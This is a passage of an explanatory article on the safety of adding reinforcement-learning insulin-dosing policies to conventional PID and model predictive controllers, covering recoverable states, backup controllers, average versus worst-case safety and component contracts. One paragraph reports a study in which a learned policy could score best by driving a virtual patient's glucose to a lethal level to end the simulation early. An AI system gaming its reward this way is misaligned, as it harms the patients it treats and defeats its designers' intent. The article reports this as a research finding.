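# Safety of combining learned reinforcement-learning policies with conventional control algorithms in medical devices

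## Closed-loop medical devices and why a learned policy is added to them

A closed-loop medical device repeatedly measures a patient's condition, computes a treatment from the measurement and delivers it without a person approving each step. Some ventilators, anaesthesia pumps, pacemakers and powered prostheses work this way. Automated insulin delivery does too. It treats type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Engineers wrote the control rules in these devices by hand. Researchers now want to add rules that a computer has learned from experience, and the safety of combining the two depends largely on how each works.

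### The feedback loop

In a closed-loop insulin device, a sensor under the skin reports glucose about every five minutes, a control algorithm calculates a dose from recent readings, and a pump delivers the dose under the skin. The sensor then registers the change in glucose, and the cycle repeats. Clinicians judge the result largely by time in range, the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and by time below range, the share below 70. Too little insulin does most of its damage over years, but too much can cause seizures, coma or death within hours.

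Delays in sensing and in insulin action make the loop hard to control. The sensor sits in the fluid between cells, where glucose trails the level in the blood, most noticeably when glucose is changing fast. Insulin action is slower still. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that rapid-acting insulin starts to act 10 to 15 minutes after delivery and peaks at one to two hours. By the time one dose peaks, the algorithm has made another 12 to 24 decisions. Because a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, many algorithms keep a running estimate of insulin on board, meaning delivered insulin that has not yet acted.

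Meals are the worst disturbance, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. Commercial devices therefore rely on the user to enter the carbohydrate in a meal, then give a meal dose, called a bolus, up front. Such devices are called "hybrid" closed loops. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) names one exception to carbohydrate counting, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which still needs a rough announcement that a meal is coming. Users sometimes forget to announce a meal or misjudge its carbohydrate. Software can try to detect the meal from the glucose trace instead, but *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026), a review of 69 studies, found detection times of 25 to 40 minutes. The insulin needed for the meal has not started to act by then.

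### Two conventional controllers

PID control (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative) computes each dose from the error, which is the gap between measured glucose and a target:

dose = k_P × (present error) + k_I × (sum of errors so far) + k_D × (change in error since the last reading)

Engineers choose the three weights, or gains. With gains invented for illustration of k_P = 0.002, k_I = 0.00002 and k_D = 0.01, a target of 110 mg/dL, a current reading of 170, a previous reading of 158 and errors so far that add up to 1,500, the dose above the background rate is 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.27 units. If glucose then stays at 170 for half an hour, as it may while the insulin is still being absorbed, the controller adds about 0.15 units at each of the next six steps, bringing the total to 1.2 units. For a person whose correction factor is 50 mg/dL (one unit eventually lowers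 glucose by 50), that is enough to bring 170 down to 110. But the controller keeps adding insulin because the reading is still 170. Designers add a correction for insulin on board to stop this. Without such modifications, PID controllers can deliver enough insulin to cause hypoglycaemia, or low glucose.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of how a patient's glucose responds to insulin and food. At each step it forecasts glucose under many possible dose sequences and picks the one that keeps the forecast closest to target without breaking set limits. It delivers only the first dose, then repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives. The model accounts for insulin that has yet to act, so MPC can cut a dose before glucose falls. In a randomised crossover trial summarised by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, people spent 74.4% of the time in range under personalised MPC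 and 63.7% under PID. Five hours after an unannounced 65-gram meal, their glucose was 181 mg/dL under MPC and 220 mg/dL under PID. Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly. If the model fits the patient badly, or the patient's insulin sensitivity shifts, MPC gives the wrong doses because its forecasts are wrong.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a training program finds the dosing rule, so the designer doesn't write it by hand. The designer specifies a state (what the algorithm observes), a set of actions (the doses it may give) and a reward (a score for each outcome). The program then searches for a policy, a rule from states to actions, that maximises the expected value of the total discounted reward, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.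 With γ = 0.99 and a step every five minutes, a reward two hours away still has 79% of its weight, which matters for a drug that peaks that late.

The training program improves the policy by exploration, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict and keeping those that score well. A bad try is harmless in a video game, but *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that exploration on people can be dangerous without proper safety constraints. Online training on patients is therefore the least attractive of the three routes.

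Offline RL avoids the experiment by training a policy on existing records. Robohub reported that researchers trained policies on recorded examples of good and bad glucose control, then tested them on 30 virtual patients. The drawback is that records cover only the doses patients actually received.

The third and most common route is to use a simulator. The standard one is the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, which uses equations to model how the liver produces glucose, the gut absorbs it and injected insulin lowers it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts it as a substitute for some preclinical testing, though its virtual patients vary less than real ones.

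A reward can lead a policy to behave in ways its designer may not expect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) scored each reading with a risk index that rates 70 mg/dL as no better than 280, and used the negative of that index as the reward. Because each step then lowers the total reward, a policy does best by ending the simulation early, which happens when glucose reaches a lethal level. They had to add a penalty of 100,000 points for that outcome, which cut the rate of catastrophic failures on six virtual patients from 4.2% to 0.2%.

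### What authorised devices contain in 2026

The controllers on the market are conventional. Galeano and colleagues list MPC in CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ, PID in the MiniMed 780G, and fuzzy logic, which encodes clinicians' rules of thumb as graded conditions, in MD-Logic. Recent launches have changed little. In June 2026 Insulet rolled out an updated Omnipod 5 algorithm with a lower glucose target. In November a tubeless version of a Tandem pump kept the company's Control-IQ+ software, which predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*. A new dosing algorithm from Beta Bionics (2026) was still under FDA review in September.

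Probably no authorised insulin device contains an RL policy, but the public record is not quite enough to confirm this. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe RL for insulin dosing as under investigation, and Galeano and colleagues name no RL controller among commercial systems. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices holds about 1,450 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* explains that the agency compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorised devices. If a device's summary omits the training method, the list cannot show whether the device uses RL.

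MiniMed (2026) advertises an "adaptive algorithm" in its Flex pump, and other makers advertise "self-learning" features, but neither phrase implies RL. Control engineers have built adaptive controllers since the 1950s, first for aircraft autopilots. The engineer fixes the form of the control law, and the device re-estimates some numbers in it from incoming data. An insulin device that updates its estimate of a person's daily insulin need is adaptive in this sense. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) point out in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* that such self-tuning controllers and RL look alike at a glance, since both start with a policy or model and refine it using the data they collect. The useful test for RL is whether somebody defined a reward and trained a policy to maximise it.

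Conversely, a policy trained by RL and then frozen before sale does not adapt, except to the extent that its inputs include the patient's recent history. A system can also use a neural network (a large adjustable formula fitted to data) without using RL. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe an experimental system that uses a network to detect meals and estimate their carbohydrate content, then recommends a meal dose from that estimate.

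### The case for a learned policy

The study by Fox and colleagues is still the clearest demonstration of what RL might add. They used an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator with 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults). The simulator tracks 13 internal variables for each patient, but the policy, a neural network, received only the last four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses, with no information about meals. They compared it with a PID controller whose gains they tuned separately for each patient. Each method ran for 90,000 simulated days, in ten-day runs with random meals and sensor noise. In a second comparison, meals were announced to both methods, and both used a standard formula for the meal dose.

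| Controller in Fox and colleagues | Median risk | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Catastrophic runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID, no meal entry | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| Learned policy, no meal entry | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| PID plus meal doses | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| Learned policy plus meal doses | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

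The benefit is real but narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. With the learned policies, time in range barely changed and patients spent slightly longer above range. Time below range did improve, and the risk index weights it heavily. The drop in median risk reported in the abstract, from 8.34 to 4.24, is relative to a fixed background insulin rate with doses for announced meals, not to PID. The best result came from combining a clinical formula, which sets the meal dose, with a learned policy that supplies the rest of the insulin.

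Part of the gain comes from faster dosing. Without meal announcements, the learned policy delivered most of its post-meal insulin within an hour, while PID took more than 90 minutes. The learned policy also took advantage of regular meal times. Making one virtual adult's meal times nearly regular reduced median risk by 24% under the learned policy and by 12% under PID.

The same experiments contain the case against trusting such a policy alone. Performance swung during training, so the choice of which version to keep mattered enormously. When the researchers kept the final version, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure, meaning glucose below 5 mg/dL. Keeping the version with the lowest risk on a separate validation set still left nearly a fifth of runs failing. The 0.07% in the table came only after they first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30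 in validation. (Virtual patients do not eat when their glucose drops, as real people would, so these counts overstate the danger somewhat.)

Rare failures were also easy to miss. A variant trained on one virtual patient and then adjusted to others failed in 20 of 9,000 runs, but none of these failures occurred with the first five random seeds, even though those runs covered more than 12 years of simulated time. Training from scratch required 16.5 years of data per patient.

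### Why researchers combine the two

Later work has mostly tried to keep the quick response while limiting the failures. In *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022) got good simulated results from a simpler design that acts every 30 to 60 minutes, but found that straightforward implementations of RL did not work properly. They also describe an earlier system that used a PID controller as the starting policy for RL and then restricted the learned doses. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines an MPC controller with several learned policies so that each offsets the other's weaknesses. In simulations without exercise, it reports the most time in range and the fewest lows among the methods compared.

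A conventional controller reacts late to an unannounced meal and needs tuning for each patient. A learned policy may do better on both counts, but it can fail in conditions that its training did not cover, and its doses are hard to explain. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) calls clinical trust a key barrier because a neural network may recommend insulin without explaining how the glucose trend or the insulin on board affected the dose. Combining the two retains a component that engineers can inspect and that clinicians have years of experience with.

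There is little evidence from people. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a 16-week study in which 15 adults used an RL system that advised on doses for high-fat meals and for exercise after eating. Time below range fell after high-fat meals, but the study had no control group. Decentrialz's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a randomised crossover trial of something closer to a combined device, meaning one in which a learned policy and a conventional controller both influence treatment. The trial compares an existing insulin algorithm, AIDANET, with the same algorithm plus an RL-trained component for bolus doses. The registry details at Syfrah (2024) give February 2025 as the date of first enrolment and July 2025 as the planned end.

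Adding a learned policy to a conventional controller creates a hazard that neither has alone. In the earlier example of a person at 170 mg/dL with a correction factor of 50, a PID controller that counts its own insulin on board delivers 1.2 units and stops, and glucose settles at 110 mg/dL. A learned policy tested alone on the same trace gives the same dose, with the same result. If one device runs both and neither counts the other's insulin, the patient receives 2.4 units and glucose falls toward 50 mg/dL, even though each part behaves exactly as it did when it passed its own tests. A shared count of insulin on board would fix this example, but the separate test results would not have revealed the need for one.

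## Safe states and recoverable states in a patient under automatic control

Just after the doubled dose, the patient has not yet been harmed and may still have a glucose of 170 mg/dL. Whether the patient is "safe" then depends on whether "safe" describes the dose, the patient's present condition, or what the device can still prevent. Engineers have a separate definition for each, and two more for harm that happens only some of the time.

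### Safe doses and safe states

A safe action is a treatment within preset limits, such as a maximum dose. A patient is in a safe state when no defined harm, such as glucose below 70 mg/dL, is occurring.

Keeping every action safe does not guarantee that the patient stays in safe states, because a fixed dose limit does not adjust for the insulin already in the body. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated a controller whose doses had to stay between 0 and 3 units per five-minute step and within 0.75 units of the previous dose. In the run analysed, these limits altered every dose the controller proposed, by 1.665 units on average. Every delivered dose was therefore a safe action, yet the ten virtual patients spent 3.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL. The limits were loose, since they allowed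 up to 36 units in an hour and these patients used about 46 in a day. But with limits fitted to each patient's insulin sensitivity, the patients still spent 3.2% of the time below 70 mg/dL.

Checking that the state is safe has a different weakness, in that it detects danger too late. A person at 150 mg/dL with far too much insulin under the skin is in a safe state until glucose falls below 70, and by then the device may be unable to do anything useful.

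### Recoverable states

A recoverable state is one from which the backup controller, the trusted controller that takes over when the device refuses the learned policy, can keep the patient in safe states from now on. A simplified example, which ignores meals and the time course of insulin, shows the difference. Suppose a person has a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and a background (basal) rate of 0.8 units an hour, and the only thing the backup controller can do is suspend the pump. An hour of suspension withholds 0.8 units, so the calculation credits it with 0.8 × 50 = 40 mg/dL. Insulin on board here means insulin beyond the background supply. With glucose at 150 mg/dL, the predicted low is:

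- with 2 units on board, 150 − 100 + 40 = 90 mg/dL
- with 3 units on board, 150 − 150 + 40 = 40 mg/dL

The sensor shows 150 in both states, and both are safe, but only the one with 2 units on board is recoverable. The boundary at this glucose is 2.4 units, where the predicted low is exactly 70. A real calculation would also have to account for the timing of each effect, because glucose could fall below 70 before the suspension made any difference.

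Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the general definition. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the device takes action a in state s, β(s) for the action the backup controller would take, and U for the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that satisfies two conditions:

- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R
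- R contains no state in U

An action a is recoverable in state s if f(s, a) is in R. Suppose the patient starts in R and, at every step, the device either takes a recoverable action or hands control to the backup controller. Either way the next state is in R, so the patient stays in R and never reaches an unsafe state. This guarantee is the basis for letting an untrusted policy dose a patient. The override check, which accepts, trims or replaces the policy's proposals, therefore has to look only one step ahead.

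In the example, with glucose at 150 and 2 units of insulin on board, a further 0.4 units leaves the patient in a recoverable state, but 0.5 does not, because it brings the predicted low to 65. With 1 unit on board, the same 0.5 units gives a predicted low of 115.

The standard illustration of recoverability is braking. A vehicle moving at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The small rover that Phan and colleagues simulated needed 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, so at 0.1 metres from a wall, its speed determined whether it could stop in time. In an insulin device, insulin on board corresponds to speed. A rover can measure its speed, but an insulin device has no sensor for insulin and has to infer the amount from the record of past doses. The proof assumes that the controllers know the full state, but according to a footnote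 in the paper, reconstructing it from past states and actions is error-prone.

The paper also applies the definition to insulin. Its safe range is 4 to 11 mmol/L (72 to 198 mg/dL), its backup controller turns the pump off, and a state counts as recoverable if glucose would never fall below 4 mmol/L once the pump is off. This test leaves out the upper limit because turning off a pump cannot bring high glucose down, so the guarantee covers only low glucose. A person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for long enough develops ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, so turning the pump off is a safe backup only for a limited time. When the researchers ran a deliberately under-trained policy alone on their model patient, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, but the runs lasted 217 steps on average, so a short test could have missed the problem.

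### What the backup controller can undo

Recoverability depends on the backup controller as much as on the patient. Recovery is hard with insulin because the pump can stop delivery but cannot remove a dose already given. The benefit of stopping is limited by how much insulin the pump would otherwise have delivered. Stopping can offset a glucose fall of 40 mg/dL an hour for the person in the example, but only 20 mg/dL an hour for someone with the same correction factor and half the basal rate.

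Some experimental devices also carry glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release stored glucose. If a dose of glucagon could raise glucose by 50 mg/dL, the person with 3 units on board would have a predicted low of 90 and would be back in the recoverable region. The evidence that this reduces lows in practice is weak. *Performance of a dual-hormone closed-loop system versus insulin-only closed-loop system in adolescents* reports a randomised crossover trial in which 11 adolescents spent 26 hours on each version of the same device. Median time below range was 1.6% with glucagon and 1.28% without it, and time in range was 68.4% with glucagon and 75.7% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a trial this small could easily miss a real benefit. Booijink, de Haan and colleagues (2026), in *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes*,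 tested another dual-hormone device at home over two weeks. They compared it with the participants' usual treatment, so the trial cannot separate the effect of glucagon from that of automation.

A ventilator has a much stronger backup action against excess pressure, because it can open a valve and lower the pressure within the same breath, though this does not reverse any lung injury that has already happened. A patient who cannot breathe unaided would survive only minutes with the ventilator off, so the backup has to keep ventilating, for example at a fixed rate and pressure. If a patient's heart depends on a pacemaker, a pause of several seconds can cause fainting, so the backup is fixed-rate pacing. A powered knee that loses all resistance on a staircase can make its wearer fall, so its backup has to be a stiff or damped joint. Anaesthesia pumps, like insulin pumps, cannot remove a drug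 they have delivered. Common intravenous anaesthetics wear off in minutes, which shortens an overdose but also means that a long suspension could wake the patient during surgery.

For these devices, the backup must be a working controller, and someone has to show that it is safe in the conditions where it will take over. With insulin, stopping delivery achieves much of what a backup needs to do, at least for an hour or two.

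### Deliberately wrong meal doses in people

Conventional insulin controllers already have to handle wrong doses, because users of hybrid devices miscount carbohydrate. Buckingham, Christiansen and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm*, cite a survey in which 82% of adults overestimated the carbohydrate in familiar foods, by 40% on average. They tested how an insulin-only model predictive controller responds to wrong meal boluses. Twelve adults spent 54 hours in a hotel and ate identical meals with the correct bolus on one day and a wrong one on another, in an order that was not random.

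At breakfast, the study compared a full bolus with a 130% bolus. Nobody's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in the four hours after the full bolus. After the 130% bolus, two of the 12 participants fell below that level, and three ate extra carbohydrate. The average lowest glucose was 121 mg/dL after the full bolus and 114 mg/dL after the 130% bolus.

The controller only partly explains this. The oversized bolus averaged 1.6 units more than the full bolus (6.7 against 5.1), but over the next four hours the controller delivered only 0.4 fewer units than after the full bolus, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the extra insulin was therefore not offset. It did little harm because glucose was high after breakfast anyway, peaking at an average of 219 mg/dL even with the larger dose.

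Participants took the full bolus at lunch on one day and no bolus on the other. Without the bolus, glucose peaked at 243 mg/dL instead of 180 mg/dL, and the controller delivered 6.6 units after the meal instead of 3.7. The extra 2.9 units replaced a little over half of the missing 5.2 units within four hours. No participant's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL. The controller compensated for the missing dose slowly but without danger, as one would expect of a device that can always add insulin later.

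*Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* (Gingras, Smaoui and colleagues, 2018) tested larger dosing errors, in random order, with a device that could also give glucagon. Participants chose a meal category instead of counting carbohydrate, so a wrong choice caused a large jump in dose. Ten adults completed each comparison.

| Breakfast in Gingras and colleagues | Bolus calculated for | Median bolus | Low-glucose episodes |
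|---|---|---|---|
| 75 g carbohydrate, right category | 65 g | 8.1 units | 0 |
| 75 g carbohydrate, category too large | 95 g | 9.2 units | 1 |
| 45 g carbohydrate, right category | 35 g | 4.8 units | 0 |
| 45 g carbohydrate, category too large | 65 g | 8.4 units | 2 |

Median time below 4 mmol/L was zero in every arm. All three low-glucose episodes followed an oversized bolus and came three to four hours after the meal. The 75-gram meal tested a smaller overdose than the researchers intended, because a built-in limit capped any meal bolus at 21% of the person's daily insulin. The cap reduced the oversized dose in seven of the ten participants, and three of those seven received the same bolus both times. The 45-gram meal is the better test because nobody reached the limit. The controller cut its own insulin from a median of 5.7 units to 4.3 after the oversized bolus (p = 0.06), which was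 3.6 units too large. Glucagon delivery barely changed.

Buckingham and colleagues summarise two earlier trials of insulin-only controllers. Chase and colleagues gave 40 adults and adolescents a 130% bolus for a meal of about 63 grams. Glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in two participants, but the group also needed eight carbohydrate treatments for lows the system predicted. Cherñavvsky and colleagues had 16 adolescents skip the bolus for a snack. Their glucose was above 250 mg/dL for 20.7% of the next four hours under automatic control and 40.3% under their usual treatment.

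Across the three studies of oversized boluses, glucose went low after about seven of the 72 meals with an oversized bolus, and extra carbohydrate probably prevented several more lows. A conventional controller can thus compensate for most single overdoses of roughly 30 to 40%, with some help from food and from the high glucose that follows a meal. None of these trials tested repeated errors. After one oversized meal bolus, the controller has hours to respond, but a learned policy could make the same mistake at every reading. An extra 0.2 units every five minutes would be hard to notice in a log, but it adds up to 2.4 units in an hour, the entire allowance at 150 mg/dL in the worked example.

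### Safety on average

In the trials by Buckingham and by Gingras, the median time below range after an oversized bolus was zero, which would be true even if almost half of the participants had gone below range. Averages can hide harm in a similar way, and many methods for training a safe policy set their limit on an average.

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary reward R a separate cost C, which scores harm, and a limit d on the expected total cost:

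maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

This is safety in expectation, where E is the average over everything that could happen, including different patients, meals and sensor errors. Phan and colleagues note that constrained policy optimisation, a well-known training method of this type, satisfies the constraint only approximately.

Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each reading below 70, with no discounting. Twenty half-hour dips in a month make up 1.4% of readings and add 120 points. A single ten-hour low in one night adds the same 120 points, and it can kill. Making the penalty depend on severity helps, but averaging still gives rare events little weight. If a death adds 100,000 points and happens in one run in a million, it raises the expected penalty by 0.1.

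In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the worst-off patients fared much worse than the average. Under their controller, patients spent an average of 3.8% of the time below range, which meets the usual clinical goal of less than 4%. But the two worst-affected of the ten virtual patients averaged 11.0%, about 2.6 hours a day, while the other eight averaged 2.0%. (The exact figures are uncertain, as another comparison in the paper gives 7.3% for the worst fifth.) With random sensor noise added, average time in range was still 77.6%, but the worst fifth spent 30.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL. When 5% of readings went missing, the worst fifth spent 37.4% of the time below that level.

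To address this problem, the MPC controller plans for bad outcomes, using a neural network to forecast glucose over the next hour. For each candidate sequence of doses, it simulates 12 versions of that hour with different sensor and delivery errors, then scores the sequence by the average cost of the worst fifth of those versions, plus a penalty for uncertain forecasts. Compared with planning for the average alone, this cut mean time below range from 6.1% to 3.8% overall and from 18.4% to 11.0% in the worst fifth of patients. The study gives no uncertainty estimates for this comparison. The planner guards only against chance errors affecting the patient it is treating, whereas the results also reflect differences between patients, and it cannot identify a patient as unusually sensitive.

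In a variant closer to a combined device, an RL policy suggested doses for the planner to consider, but MPC still made the choice. Average time below range was slightly higher with RL than without it (4.0% versus 3.8%), and time in range was about 1.5 percentage points lower. In the worst-off fifth of patients, however, time below range was 6.7% with RL and 11.0% without it. Whether a safety constraint favours including RL therefore depends on whether it applies to the average or to the worst-off patients. The researchers regard this result as exploratory, partly because they did not give the two planners equal chances to finish their search.

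### Safety with a stated probability

A different kind of requirement limits how often harm may occur at all. For a period of T steps and a permitted failure probability δ, it reads:

P(sₜ is safe for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

Any drop below the glucose threshold counts as a failure, however brief, and time spent in the safe range does not offset it. The probability of failure means little unless the period it covers is stated. An insulin device that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a dangerous low, about 10% of users would have at least one such low within a year. Fox and colleagues' learned policy failed in 0.07% of ten-day runs without meal announcements. If ten-day periods are also independent, it would fail at least once in about 2.5% of virtual patients over a year.

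A 99% probability of safety across a patient population could mean that each patient faces a small risk, or that the device fails every time for one patient in a hundred. To exclude the second case, the safety requirement has to hold for each patient separately, and developers rarely have enough data on one person to show that it does.

A stated probability can also become inaccurate when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their forecasts to give ranges that should contain the true glucose 90% of the time. The ranges did so 90.8% of the time under normal simulated conditions but 87.2% of the time with unannounced meals, even though their average width had grown from 48.6 to 62.4 mg/dL. In the worked example, a range 48.6 mg/dL wide centred on the predicted low of 90 would extend down to about 66. The state with 2 units on board is recoverable by the central forecast, but a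 developer who wanted the whole range above 70 would have to reject it.

### Contracts between components

Even a precise definition of safety for the whole device does not specify what each component must do, so engineers can give each component an assume-guarantee contract. The contract lists the component's inputs and outputs, what it assumes about the inputs, and what it guarantees about the outputs if those assumptions hold. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, use such contracts to extend Simplex, a design in which a verified controller takes over from an unverified one when danger is close. Simplex is decades old, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, still uses it as the basis for protecting systems with learned components while they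 run.

Under the proof rule, if component M₁ guarantees q whenever p holds, and component M₂ guarantees p unconditionally, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee q. Engineers can therefore verify the components separately, as long as some other component guarantees each assumption. Phan and colleagues point out that giving each component its own safety backup is not enough, because the components interact.

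In their rover, a planning component guarantees that the battery always holds enough energy to return to the last charging station. This guarantee depends on the navigation component retracing the route within a stated energy limit. Only navigation's backup controller guarantees that limit, so when planning switches to its backup, navigation must switch too. The researchers call this coordinated switching. In a simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge and arrived with 0.07. The guarantee held, but the researchers had assumed that the return trip would use no more energy than the outward trip. If it had used about a quarter of one per cent more, the rover would have been stranded.

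The insulin controller in the hotel study used something similar. For high-fat dinners, it could deliver half of the meal bolus up front and the rest over four hours. If the MPC algorithm commanded the pump to suspend, the device also cancelled the remainder of the bolus. This happened within an hour for seven of the 12 participants. Otherwise, the pump would have kept delivering the meal bolus despite the command to suspend.

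A contract for the simplified insulin example could look like this, with g for measured glucose and u for the proposed dose:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pump and dose log | The tube under the skin is in place | Delivers no more than the commanded dose, stops on command, and counts insulin from every source before the next decision |
| Learned policy | Nothing | Sends proposals only to the conventional controller |
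| Conventional controller | The log is complete, g is no higher than true glucose, and one unit lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL | Allows a dose only if g − 50 × (insulin on board + u) + 40 ≥ 70, and otherwise suspends the pump |

The safety guarantee assumes nothing about the learned policy's doses, so nobody has to verify the neural network. The guarantee depends on the conventional controller and the dose log, and on an assumption about the patient's body that engineers cannot enforce. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by more than 50 mg/dL, the guarantee no longer applies.

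The patient with the doubled dose shows how a failed assumption can turn a recoverable state into a low. At 170 mg/dL with 2.4 units on board, the predicted low with suspension is 170 − 120 + 40 = 90 mg/dL, so the state is recoverable if the pump stops now. But if the log omits the learned policy's 1.2 units, the conventional controller does not suspend delivery, and its rule would allow another 1.6 units. The patient then goes low, although stopping the pump would have prevented it.

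## Learned policies that adjust the settings of a conventional controller

In one design, the conventional controller computes every insulin dose and the learned policy changes only the controller's settings. Because the policy never commands the pump, it cannot add insulin that goes uncounted. The settings might be the gains of a PID controller, the background insulin rate, or the carbohydrate ratio, which is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Clinicians already adjust such settings at appointments, and a learned policy could adjust them every day.

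### A fast loop and a slow loop

The device then runs two loops at different speeds:

- every five minutes, the controller computes a dose: uₜ = κ(sₜ; θₖ)
- once a day, the learned policy updates the settings: θₖ₊₁ = Π(θₖ + π(yₖ))

Here κ is the conventional control law, sₜ is the patient's state and θₖ is the list of settings used on day k. The learned policy π takes a summary of that day's glucose, yₖ, and returns a change to each setting. If a new setting falls outside its permitted range, Π moves it to the nearest permitted value.

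The argument for this design is that the learned policy has limited control over the dose and can change it only slowly. *A dual mode adaptive basal-bolus advisor based on reinforcement learning* (Sun, Jankovic and colleagues, 2019) adjusts a pump's background rate and three carbohydrate ratios using the previous day's glucose, and caps each daily change at 5%. With a ratio of 10 grams per unit, a 60-gram meal gets 6 units. After the largest permitted change, it gets 6.3 units, which lowers glucose by a further 16 mg/dL if the correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit. Halving the ratio would take 14 days of changes in the same direction. A clinician checking the log during that time could notice the change because clinicians use this ratio every day, whereas they would have no such warning with a neural network that proposes doses directly.

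### Are all the permitted settings safe?

Designers usually limit each setting separately, but the dose depends on several settings at once, so a combination of allowed settings can still be unsafe. Even if every allowed combination were safe, a sequence of them might not be safe.

Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*, developed a later version of the same advisor, called ABBA, for people who inject insulin by hand. It uses an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program estimates long-run cost and another part changes the policy to reduce it. The policy adjusts the daily background dose, three carbohydrate ratios and three "physiologic state" factors, and a standard formula then gives each meal dose:

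dose = (carbohydrate / ratio + (glucose − target) / correction factor) × state factor − insulin on board

Each ratio and factor can vary from half its starting value to double. For a person at target glucose with no insulin on board, a starting ratio of 10 grams per unit and a state factor of 1 give 6 units for a 60-gram meal. The limits also allow a ratio of 5 and a factor of 2, though the learned policy may never select them. Those settings give 24 units for the same meal, and if each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra 18 units are enough to kill.

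ABBA also has a supervisory policy, a fixed rule that lowers a carbohydrate ratio after high glucose and raises it after low glucose. When glucose has been out of range, the program averages the rule's adjustment with the learned policy's, giving each equal weight, so the rule cannot veto a learned adjustment. For example, if the learned policy would cut the ratio by 20% after a low and the rule would raise it by 5%, the ratio is still cut. The rule does not affect the background dose or the state factors.

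ABBA nevertheless performed well in simulation. Panagiotou and colleagues simulated 101 adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2 for 90 days, and compared ABBA with the same kind of advisor using fixed settings.

| 90 days in the study by Panagiotou and colleagues | In range | Below 70 | Low-glucose episodes | Average lowest glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, fixed settings | 70.6% | 4.4% | 35.1 | 50 mg/dL |
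| Type 1, ABBA | 80.1% | 0.9% | 10.9 | 47 mg/dL |
| Type 2, fixed settings | 68.3% | 7.9% | 52.8 | 73 mg/dL |
| Type 2, ABBA | 80.1% | 1.0% | 11.7 | 65 mg/dL |

Episodes of low blood glucose became much rarer, but the lowest reading was no higher on average. The fixed settings were also a weak comparison, because they started up to 10% off and were not changed for three months. Any regular adjustment, including a clinician's, might have achieved part of the gain. The virtual patients always followed the advice and never exercised. Panagiotou and colleagues planned a randomised trial in people, called MELISSA.

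Sun and colleagues used a rule to prevent the dangerous combination of raising the background rate and meal insulin on the same day. If the policy calls for both, the background rate rises and the carbohydrate ratio stays the same. But the rule also blocks a cut in meal insulin on days when the policy cuts the background rate after low glucose readings.

### From safe settings to a safe sequence

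A sequence of settings can be unsafe even if engineers have properly tested every permitted setting, because insulin delivered under one setting remains in the patient's body when the next takes effect.

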